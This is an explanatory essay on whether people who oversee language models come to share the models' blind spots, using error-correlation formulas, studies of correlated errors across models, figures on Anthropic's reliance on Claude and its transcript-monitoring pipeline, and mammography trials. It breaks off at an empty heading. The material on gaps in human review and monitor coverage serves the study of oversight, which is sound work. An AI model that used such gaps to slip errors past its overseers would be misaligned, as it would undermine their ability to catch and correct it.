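# Whether people who oversee language models come to share the models' errors

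## What it means for an overseer to converge with a model

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. People who oversee language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do much of this work with the help of language models. If they rely on a model for long enough, they may start to make its mistakes and so stop noticing them, which would make their oversight less valuable.

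Suppose a software reviewer has used a coding assistant every working day for a year. She switches it off and reviews some code that the same model wrote to fetch a customer's invoice. The code checks that the user has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to them, so any customer could read another's bills by changing a number in the request. She misses this error, as the model did, and the company releases the code.

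This case is made up, and even a real one would prove little by itself. She might have missed the same flaw before she ever used the assistant, or she might be a worse reviewer in general than she was a year ago. The change counts as convergence only if her own judgement has moved toward the model's and stays there when she reviews without a model answer. The missing ownership check would then be a blind spot, a class of cases in which a person or a model is reliably wrong and does not notice. When the model and the overseer get a case wrong in the same way, nobody objects, and the result is a joint error.

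### Who the overseers are

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that harm becomes rarer and less severe. It can happen in real time, as when a radiologist corrects one AI-generated report, or in aggregate, as when a developer notices that a system's performance has drifted and retrains it. For language models, an overseer is a person whose job is to find a model's errors or judge its safety, and three kinds of worker fit that description.

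A reviewer reads a particular output, such as a code change or a draft report, and should catch any flaws before anyone acts on it. A rater scores or compares a model's answers, and developers use the scores in training, so a rater's mistake can affect many answers besides the one they misjudged. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which a tired overseer approves quickly, training treats the approval as success, and the system drifts toward confident, skimmable summaries that invite more quick approvals. The paper does not measure this loop.

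Red-teamers look for requests or situations that make a model behave dangerously. They should catch failures that nobody has seen yet, which takes some imagination. If neither the red-teamer nor the model helping her brainstorm comes up with an attack, nobody tries it, and the model being tested passes.

Researchers design the tests, interpret the results and judge how far to trust a system. They should catch a bad assumption in a test that everyone else accepts. A researcher who plans experiments with a model may never run a comparison that the model doesn't suggest.

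Gaube and colleagues write that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Convergence would make the overseer less able to identify only certain errors, so her average score could easily hide it.

### Why a second judge helps only where it fails differently

Suppose the model writes a hundred pieces of code, and ten of them contain a flaw that it did not detect. A reviewer checks all hundred and judges 90% of them correctly. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she catches about nine of the ten flaws. With the same accuracy, she catches none if her mistakes fall on exactly the ten flawed pieces.

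A weaker reviewer who is wrong about two cases in ten, and whose mistakes are also unrelated to the model's, catches about eight of the ten flaws. That makes her a far better safeguard than a more accurate colleague who shares the model's blind spots. She could then spend a year learning from the model and halve her error rate. Her employer would see only that improvement, even if her remaining errors were the same as the model's and she now caught none of the flaws.

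Real overseers fall somewhere between these extremes. The important measure is error correlation, which is how much more often two judges are wrong on the same cases than their separate error rates would produce by chance. Together with those error rates, it can be used to estimate how many flaws both judges will miss.

### Three things that look like convergence

Deference is the easiest thing to confuse with convergence. An overseer defers when she accepts the model's answer while she can see it, with no lasting change in her own judgement. Mitchell and colleagues review two familiar causes. With automation bias, people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. With anchoring, people agree with a system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. Taking the answer away helps distinguish deference from convergence. If the reviewer spots the missing ownership check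 once she can no longer see the model's verdict on the code, she was deferring.

This test needs some care with reviewers, because they are checking the model's own work. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They also cite a finding that experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program). If the model also wrote the tests, a developer who has switched off the assistant can still be relying on it. A cleaner trial would give reviewers human-written code that contains the kind of flaw the model usually misses and has no model-written tests.

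Skill loss is a different kind of change, in which the overseer gets worse in general but isn't drawn toward the model's particular mistakes. This is the main concern of Mitchell and colleagues, who sum up their case as "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to 1983, when Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less its operator practises, and the less ready the operator is on the rare occasions when a person is needed. Mitchell and colleagues bring together studies of automation and AI use that report weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and fading skills.

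They also address the objection that these effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, much as people learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an AI agent takes actions that the user must authorize, often several steps into a plan. This seems right about the difference in workload, but it is weaker evidence that the damage lasts, since the support they add at that point is mostly self-reports, plus an EEG study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model.

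Even if overseers do lose skill, that does not establish that they converge with the model. A pilot who is out of practice at flying by hand makes mistakes, but they need not resemble the autopilot's. To tell skill loss from convergence, one has to look at where the new errors fall. An overseer who has only lost skill should get worse both on cases the model handles well and on cases it gets wrong, whereas the new errors of an overseer who is converging should cluster on the model's failures and repeat its wrong answers.

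A reviewer who is losing her skills will probably make mistakes on difficult cases first, and the model probably fails on many of those too, so their errors may overlap even if she isn't picking up the model's. Comparing the users of two models that make different errors can help distinguish the two explanations. If each model's users drift toward that model's errors, a general loss of skill is a poor explanation.

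Prior overlap requires no change in the overseer. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then adjust them using people's ratings, so an overseer will share some mistakes with a model before she starts using it. Distinguishing this from convergence requires a baseline, either the reviewer's own results from before she had the assistant or, if those are unavailable, the results of similar reviewers who never used one. If she missed ownership checks just as often before she had the assistant, she did not learn to miss them from it.

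The baseline must also use a fixed version of the model. Developers keep retraining their models, partly on human judgements, so agreement between a person and a model can rise because the model changed. A sound study would therefore compare the overseer's earlier and later answers with the same set of model answers, without showing the overseer any of that set. No study found so far has followed working overseers over time in this way, so most of the evidence on convergence comes from research on related questions and applies to overseers only by inference.

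### How far the laboratories already rely on their models

Reliance is much better documented than convergence, at least for one company. The most detailed figures come from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

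Anthropic defines "led" using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that at the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and the human only supervises. So for roughly a quarter of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, humans contribute little beyond oversight. In February the share was below 1%.

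To produce the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude examined how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and separate Claude graders assigned the automation levels. That may well be the only practical way to grade so many tasks, but if Claude consistently misjudges its own role, the error will affect the number that outsiders use to judge how much Anthropic depends on Claude.

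The share is higher for code. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, cites Anthropic's share prospectus as reporting that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much per day as in 2024. The multiple is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not specify what counts as a contribution. But people can't read 45 times faster than they did in 2024, so they presumably now skim much of this code, sample it, or have a model read it.

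Reliance on the model appeared lower a year earlier, when Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53. Staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it, and Anthropic said typical use involved active supervision and validation. These figures are self-reported and the 2026 figures are grades from a model, so they can't be read as a single trend, though the direction of change is hard to doubt.

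Researchers also rely on models for research judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. It is unclear whether "matched" means choosing the same step or an equally good one. If it means the same step, better models are the most likely reason for the rise, but the figure would also rise if researchers had picked up Claude's habits.

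METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. METR's best guess was that AI help explained much of the change, but it judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. The speed-up may be confined to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative.

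METR takes no payment from the AI companies for its work, but Chan and Huamani note that companies have given it access and tokens (units of model usage), which it applies to evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator can be financially independent of a laboratory and still use that laboratory's model in its own thinking.

People also see only a small fraction of what the models do. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, KSL reports, and an automatic screen blocked about one in 47,000 of their more than a billion decisions that month. A second system checks actions afterwards. According to IT之家, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer. A failure that neither system picks out is unlikely to reach that reviewer, however independent her judgement. Convergence therefore can't explain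 every error that gets past human oversight, because people never see some of them.

### Where the disagreement lies

On one view, oversight is useful because the overseer judges differently from the model, and relying on the model weakens oversight by reducing that difference. The loss is hard to notice, because the overseer raises fewer objections whether they are missing more errors or the model is making fewer.

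The opposing view is that reliance does little harm, because overseers with a good model catch more errors in total than they would alone. On this view, much of the apparent convergence is either errors that overseers and the model already shared or deference that ends when the model's answer is hidden. Organisations can then keep the remaining harm manageable by changing how they arrange the work.

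Part of the dispute is about whether AI help causes homogenization, meaning that the outputs of different people who use the same or similar models become more alike. Homogenization matters most for red-teamers and researchers, whose value as a group depends on trying different things. Ten red-teamers may have better ideas on average but still try fewer kinds of attack than before, if they all have the same ideas.

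A narrower range of output would not show that anyone's judgement had changed. Whether people absorb a model's errors and keep making them after the help stops is a separate question. If the errors stop too, people were deferring to the model, and hiding its answer solves the problem. If the errors persist, a reviewer can miss the same things the model misses even when she works alone.

Overseers may differ from ordinary users in how readily they converge with a model. They know the subject, and their employers pay them to doubt what they read, which ought to protect them. But they also spend far more hours with a model's output than most users do, and see many correct answers for every wrong one, which could make them less guarded. It is not obvious which effect is stronger, and results from ordinary users cannot settle it.

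The remaining question is whether organisations can prevent convergence through measures they are willing to adopt. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, for instance, that overseers record their own view before they see the model's. But they also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and overseers who resent a safeguard may learn to click through it without thinking.

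## The case that convergence weakens oversight

People who think that reliance on models weakens oversight argue that a second judge helps only where she makes different errors from the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes this argument about software security, where one family of models increasingly writes the code, defends it and tests it for vulnerabilities.

Ghanem criticises how organisations certify independence. Under IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, a checker is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two firms can meet these criteria and still license the same model, so the checker will tend to miss what the developer missed. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property of a pair of judges that must be measured, and extends the idea to people. A reviewer may be independent of one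 model but not of another, and her independence from a given model "erodes with exposure and must be protected by design".

Ghanem supports the last claim partly with an experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. Ghanem interprets this as people adopting the assistant's assumptions. But they had the assistant available while they worked, so deferring to it would explain the result at least as well as a lasting change in their thinking.

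### How many errors get past both judges

Suppose a model and a reviewer each judge the same set of claims as true or false. The model is wrong on a share p₁ of them and the reviewer on a share p₂. Each claim has only one wrong answer, so when both are wrong they agree, and the reviewer doesn't object. If their errors were independent, this would happen on a share p₁p₂ of the claims.

To allow for related errors, give each judge a score of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the joint-error rate. That average equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance of the scores, which is their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations. A score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which gives:

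joint-error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the error correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use the same formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to calculate how often two language models will both accept a false claim.

A model might be wrong on 10% of 1,000 claims and its reviewer on 20%. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0, they share 20 errors, and the reviewer catches 80 of the model's 100. The standard deviations of their errors are 0.3 and 0.4, so each 0.1 increase in ρ adds 12 shared errors. At a ρ of 0.3 they share 56 errors and she catches only 44, and at about 0.67 she catches none, though neither has become less accurate.

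With ρ at 0, she disagrees with the model on 260 claims and is wrong about 180 of them. With ρ at 0.3, she disagrees on 188 and is wrong about 144. Her manager might well think she was improving, because she raises fewer false alarms, the work moves faster, and nobody has noticed the 36 extra errors that get through.

Working with the model might also make her more accurate, and the last two rows of this table cover that possibility.

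| Reviewer's error rate | ρ | Joint errors | Model errors caught | Mistaken objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 20 | 80 | 180 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 56 | 44 | 144 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 19 | 81 | 81 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 37 | 63 | 63 |

If she halves her error rate and ρ rises only to 0.1, she catches slightly more errors than she did at the start. If ρ rises to 0.3, she catches 17 fewer than at the start, and she would have to cut her error rate to about 3.5% to make up the loss.

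Assuming that ρ starts at 0 makes the argument look stronger than it is, because most reviewers share some errors with a model before they use it. If a reviewer started at 0.2 and halved her error rate, ρ could rise to about 0.38 before she caught fewer errors than she used to. The size of the harm therefore depends on where she started and how much she learned, as well as on how far she has converged.

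### Why errors fall on the same cases

Engineers ran into this problem decades ago when trying to make critical software, such as flight-control programs, safer. One proposal was to have separate teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agreed on. This relied on the teams' mistakes being unrelated, so that a handful of versions would hardly ever fail together. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why versions can be expected to fail together more often than that, even if the teams never speak to each other.

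In Eckhardt and Lee's model, each input has a difficulty, which is the proportion of programmers whose version of the program would fail on it. If you pick two versions at random, the chance that both fail on an input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this chance is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The versions therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

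They illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. An excess like this can matter a great deal when failures are rare. In one of their examples, about 99% of inputs never cause a failure. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the chance of system failure below one in a billion, whereas their model requires seventeen. They had to assume how difficulty varied across inputs in that example, but Knight and Leveson later tested 27 separately written programs and found more joint failures than independence predicts.

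Ghanem applies the model to a builder and a checker, who may find different things hard. Let b be the chance that the builder gets a given case wrong and t the chance that the checker misses the error. The escape rate, meaning the share of cases in which an error gets past both, is:

escape rate = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E is an average over cases, and the covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the builder tend to be hard for the checker too.

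Suppose 800 of the 1,000 claims are routine and 200 are hard. The model is wrong on 5% of the routine claims and 30% of the hard ones, and the reviewer is wrong on 10% and 60%. Their overall error rates are still 10% and 20%, but now there are 40 joint errors, twice as many as independence predicts. The extra joint errors occur because some claims are hard for both of them, not because the reviewer has learned anything from the model.

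Then she spends a year working with the model. She gets better at routine claims, which the model mostly handles well, and her error rate on them falls to 5%. On the hard claims she picks up some of the model's habits, and her error rate rises to 80%. Overall she is still wrong 20% of the time, but joint errors rise from 40 to 50.

Ghanem's explanation for why a common source of habits has this effect is clearest when a model checks its own work. A model that tends to write a certain kind of flaw also tends not to flag it, because it assigns a low probability to that code being wrong. Something similar could happen to a person. The reviewer who didn't notice that the invoice code lacked an ownership check had spent a year reading code from the same assistant, and code without that check may have come to look complete to her.

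Ghanem expects the errors of a person and a model to be less correlated at first than those of two models, because people and models learn from different material and by different processes. He points out that inputs altered to fool a trained classifier affect people much less, and only under severe time pressure. If he is right, overseers' errors start out partly independent of the model's, and convergence could reduce that independence.

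An overseer would have to pick up a model's way of reasoning, as well as its answers, to share its errors on claims it has never commented on. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that models standardise reasoning, style and points of view. Training teaches a model to predict likely text, which favours common phrases and mainstream opinions. People who read enough of a model's output may start to write and think in similar ways, and their writing then affects what other people regard as normal.

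The part about reasoning matters most for overseers. Developers have had great success with chain-of-thought, in which a model works through a problem in explicit steps. Sourati and colleagues worry that users will come to see this as the correct way to reason and neglect more intuitive or associative thinking. A reviewer who senses a problem in a piece of code but can't yet explain it might then let the code through. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* quotes Sourati as saying that models "subtly redefine what counts as credible speech, correct perspective, or even good reasoning".

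In the same article, Sourati expects people who don't use models to feel pressure to conform to those who do. If so, a study that used non-users as a baseline could underestimate convergence. The evidence doesn't fully support the argument, though. Sourati and colleagues draw mostly on short studies of writing, opinions and ideas, which did not test whether people could still find errors, and they acknowledge that long-term studies of users are lacking.

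### What a team loses when its members think alike

Much oversight is done by teams, and a team can get worse at its job while each of its members gets better. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact formula for this while studying groups of neural networks that pool their numerical answers by averaging:

group error = average member error − spread

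The errors are squared distances from the truth, and the spread is the average squared distance of the members' answers from the group's answer. The relationship holds because, before squaring, each member's error is the group's error plus her deviation from the group's answer. When you square and average these sums, the cross terms cancel because the deviations add up to zero.

For example, suppose a program has 50 security flaws and two red-teamers estimate how many there are. One says 40 and the other says 70. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. Their joint estimate is 55, and its squared error is 25. Each estimate is 15 away from the joint estimate, so the spread is 225, and 250 − 225 = 25.

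A year later both red-teamers work with the same model and both say 60. One is as far off as before and the other is closer, so their average squared error has fallen to 100. But because their estimates are the same, there is no spread to subtract, and the team's estimate is off by 10 instead of 5. An employer who scored them separately would conclude that the model had helped.

This formula applies when people average their estimates, but many reviews don't combine answers that way. One reviewer who spots a missing ownership check should be able to stop the release, however confident her colleagues are. Under that rule, the important measure is how often every reviewer misses the same flaw.

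Suppose three reviewers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated. If one objection is enough to block a release, a flaw gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.8% of the time. Under a majority vote, a flaw gets through 10.4% of the time. If the reviewers' errors become identical, both figures rise to 20%, which is roughly double the majority-vote rate and 25 times the single-objection rate. With independent reviewers, the single-objection rule would also hold up almost half of the sound releases, but it is the natural choice for failures that an organisation must not let through even once.

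Defenders of diverse teams sometimes rely on a bolder result. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem about groups of problem-solvers who take turns improving an answer until nobody can improve it. They concluded that "diversity trumps ability", meaning that a randomly chosen group can beat a group of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers tend to get stuck in the same places.

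The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls their arguments "fundamentally flawed" and presents the theorem as a misuse of mathematics in social science. The theorem's assumptions already contain much of its conclusion. It assumes that for every wrong answer, some solver in the population can improve on it, so a large enough random group will always reach the right one. It also allows the same solver to appear many times, so the group of the "best" that the random group beats can be copies of a single individual.

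That makes the theorem poor evidence that a diverse panel of overseers would beat an expert one. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* simulated groups choosing between two options and identified conditions that favour diversity and conditions that favour ability. The paper also cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical problems. Code review seems closer to a difficult technical problem. But the case against convergence doesn't depend on Hong and Page's theorem, because it relies only on the formulas for joint errors and group error, which hold for experts and novices alike.

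### Why asking several models restores little

Different models make many of the same mistakes, so an organisation that responds by giving its reviewers several models from different companies may find that one doesn't catch what another misses.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more models' mistakes overlap than chance would predict given their accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. The trend is a problem for oversight because, as models improve, people find it harder to spot their errors and are more tempted to leave the checking to other models. In a separate test, nine models acting as judges gave higher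 marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they are not values of ρ. But they mean that a reviewer who asks a second model about a wrong answer will often have it confirmed.

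Voting doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5% right. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, some model had answered correctly. This is the best argument for consulting several models, since their disagreement can alert a reviewer to a problem. But she still needs independent judgement to decide which model to believe, and she may be losing that judgement.

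It would help to know how much independent information a panel of models really contains. Suppose n judges have equally variable errors and each pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then the variance of one judge's error multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m fully independent judges it would be multiplied by 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

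m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their average error correlation was 0.391, so the effective number was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more models of the same kind would barely help, because the effective number approaches 1/ρ, about 2.6, as n grows. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

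Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The most similar pair in Kohli's panel was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, with a correlation of 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues got a similar result from 15 models by reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method of doing this, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose slightly. The researchers estimate that correlation accounts for only about half of these joint errors, so choosing a more accurate checker can matter more than choosing an unrelated one.

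Kohli counted the answer that most of 100 human annotators chose as correct, so some of the models' errors on ambiguous sentences may have been reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8, though this treats the annotators as interchangeable. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but the trend that Goel and colleagues found gives little reason to expect the newer models' errors to be less alike.

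Adding a human reviewer to the nine models would raise the effective number from 2.18 to 3.18 if she were about as accurate as they are, her errors were unrelated to theirs, and the panel weighted her answer accordingly. No number of extra models could raise it that far. If her errors became as correlated with the models' errors as theirs are with one another, she would raise it only to 2.21, even though she was just as accurate and did the same amount of work.

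### What the argument takes for granted

All of this shows how a rise in an overseer's ρ with a model would weaken oversight. The studies of models can't show whether using a model raises ρ, because two models can have similar errors without any person having learned from either.

Ghanem hypothesises that human independence erodes but does not claim to have shown it. He proposes comparing reviewers who see the machine's verdict before recording their own judgement with reviewers who see it afterwards. The experiment would be useful, but the groups could differ simply because the first deferred to the verdict, even if their ability to judge independently had not eroded.

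The size of any rise in ρ is also unknown, and the 0.3 in the example of 1,000 claims is only an illustration. If ρ rose by 0.02, the reviewer would catch only two or three fewer errors, and even a small gain in accuracy could outweigh that. Her ρ might instead fall, because someone who has spent a year correcting a model has seen many of its mistakes and may have learned where to look for them.

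## The case that convergence does little harm

People who think convergence does little harm make two main arguments. The first is that when a model is more accurate than its overseer, an overseer who moves toward the model's judgement is learning, and should catch more errors as a result. The second is that overseers never had much independence to lose, because people and models tend to find the same things hard.

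### When moving toward a model is learning

The reviewer in the earlier example checks 1,000 claims after a model has judged them and got 100 wrong. At first she is wrong about 200. After a year of working with the model she is wrong about only 80, but the correlation between her errors and the model's (ρ) has risen to 0.5. The joint-error formula now gives about 49 shared errors, so she catches about 51 of the model's 100.

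This makes her a better safeguard only if ρ started above about 0.24. If her errors were unrelated to the model's at first, they shared 20 errors and she caught the other 80, so she has become much worse at catching the model's errors. If ρ started at 0.3, they shared 56 and she caught 44, so she has become slightly better. An employer who knows only that her error rate fell and ρ rose can't tell whether she has become a better safeguard.

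If her ρ started at 0.3, it rose even though she now shares fewer errors with the model. The errors only she made fell from 144 to 31, while the shared ones fell just from 56 to 49, so most of her remaining errors are shared. A rise in ρ is therefore weak evidence that someone has picked up a model's mistakes. Researchers would also need to count the shared errors.

Her objections have also become more useful. She used to raise 188, of which 44 were right. Now she raises 82, of which 51 are right, so her colleagues waste much less time looking into wrong ones.

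Which errors to count also depends on what happens after the reviewer objects. If an objection leads to a further check that settles the matter, joint errors are the right ones to count. If her verdict replaces the model's, all the errors in the final result are hers, and ρ makes no difference. In that case, her review used to double the errors, from the model's 100 to her 200, and now it cuts them to 80.

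A large enough gain in accuracy outweighs any amount of convergence, because two judges can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. If the reviewer were wrong about only 20 claims, she would catch at least 80 of the model's 100 errors, even if she had learned all 20 of her mistakes from it.

But she can't get there by copying the model. Suppose her errors are initially unrelated to the model's, and she then adopts its view on a random half of claims and keeps her own on the rest. Her error rate falls from 20% to 15%, which looks like learning, but the number of errors they share rises from 20 to 60. If she adopts all its views, her error rate falls to 10%, but she catches none of the model's errors.

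An overseer will catch more of the model's errors than before only if she learns something that helps her judge claims the model gets wrong. This seems quite possible. For example, a reviewer might first hear about ownership checks from a coding assistant, and later notice that the same assistant left one out of the code that fetches an invoice. The learning argument therefore depends on overseers mostly picking up general knowledge from a model rather than its verdicts.

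### How much accuracy matters in pairs of models

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families barely reduces joint errors, which gives the learning argument some support. They tested 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset, using five datasets in all. They read each model's judgement with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

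With one kind of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Their ρ was lower (0.35 against 0.42), but both models accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time, against 8.4% for pairs from the same family. This happened because two of the five families contained only one model each. Those two models appeared only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, the figure was 8.4% for both kinds of pair.

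Better accuracy made more difference. Gorbett and colleagues also compared the probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers, adjusted so that both methods accepted the same number of claims. Two models' answers accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for the other kind of probe. The probes' errors were no less correlated than the answers' errors (0.28 against 0.25), so the improvement came from accuracy, as with the reviewer who learns a lot without becoming more independent.

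The researchers' estimate that correlation accounts for about half of joint errors applies to judges who are wrong about a fifth of the time. If two judges are each wrong on 20% of claims and ρ is 0.3, both are wrong on 4% of claims by chance and on another 4.8% because of the correlation. If each is wrong on 5%, the figures are 0.25% and 1.4%. So correlation accounts for a larger share of joint errors as overseers and models become more accurate. For the reviewer who is wrong on 8% of claims, it accounts for 41 of the 49 joint errors.

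The formula applies to people as well as models, but the percentages may not hold for people. No people took part in the study, the models judged ready-made claims instead of each other's work, and no model was changed by exposure to another. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted also ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so even among models, model family was a poor guide to how well one would check another.

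Measuring joint errors normally requires cases with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest detecting some joint errors without such cases by showing both judges a claim and its opposite. A judge who accepts both statements must be wrong about the false one, so if both judges do this, they have made a joint error. Depending on the dataset, the method found between 30% and 78% of the joint errors in the models' adjusted answers. It would probably find a far smaller share of an experienced reviewer's joint errors, because she would seldom accept both a claim and its opposite.

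### When the model corrects the experts

The learning argument becomes stronger as models overtake the people who check them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists who also supplied the answers. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and other tools, got 49 right.

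The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and Astra was right in every one of these cases. A specialist who had moved toward Astra's judgement on those problems would have become more accurate.

However, the specialists found their mistakes because their answers differed from Astra's. If one of them had made the same mistake as Astra, the researchers would have marked the answer correct and had no reason to recheck it. This could have happened, since some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems. Physicists can also settle such a disagreement by redoing the calculation, whereas a red-teamer who disagrees with a model about whether a behaviour is dangerous often has no similar way to find out who is right.

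There is also good evidence from breast cancer screening that AI help can raise the number of problems people find in routine work, though the AI there analyses images and isn't a language model. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, so it missed about a quarter fewer. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Slightly fewer women in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), but that difference could easily be chance.

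*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the radiologists worked. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could always see. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists first read the images unmarked, then looked again with the software's marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall the women in the riskiest 1% unless the software had obviously raised a false alarm.

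In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In both groups, a second reader could see the first reader's conclusion. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI arrangement reduced the number of readings by 44.3%. It removed the second human reader from most examinations, yet it still found more cancers in the later results.

This is a serious problem for the claim that AI help generally weakens human checking. But the software had an advantage that language models may lack. Its developers trained it partly on cancers confirmed by biopsy, including some that were visible on earlier mammograms but missed by radiologists. It could therefore learn what radiologists tend to miss from evidence that didn't depend on their judgement. Language models learn largely from people's writing and ratings, which can contain the overseers' own mistakes.

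The trial also can't show whether the radiologists converged with the software. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read for. If months of using the software had changed their judgement, the change would have affected their readings in both groups, so comparing the groups would not have revealed it.

Overseers don't always need to see an AI's answer, or come to judge as it does, to benefit from its accuracy. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it, and this worked better than conventional reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*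 reports that, in the same trial, one radiologist plus the AI detected at least about as many cancers as two radiologists.

### Counting the same evidence twice

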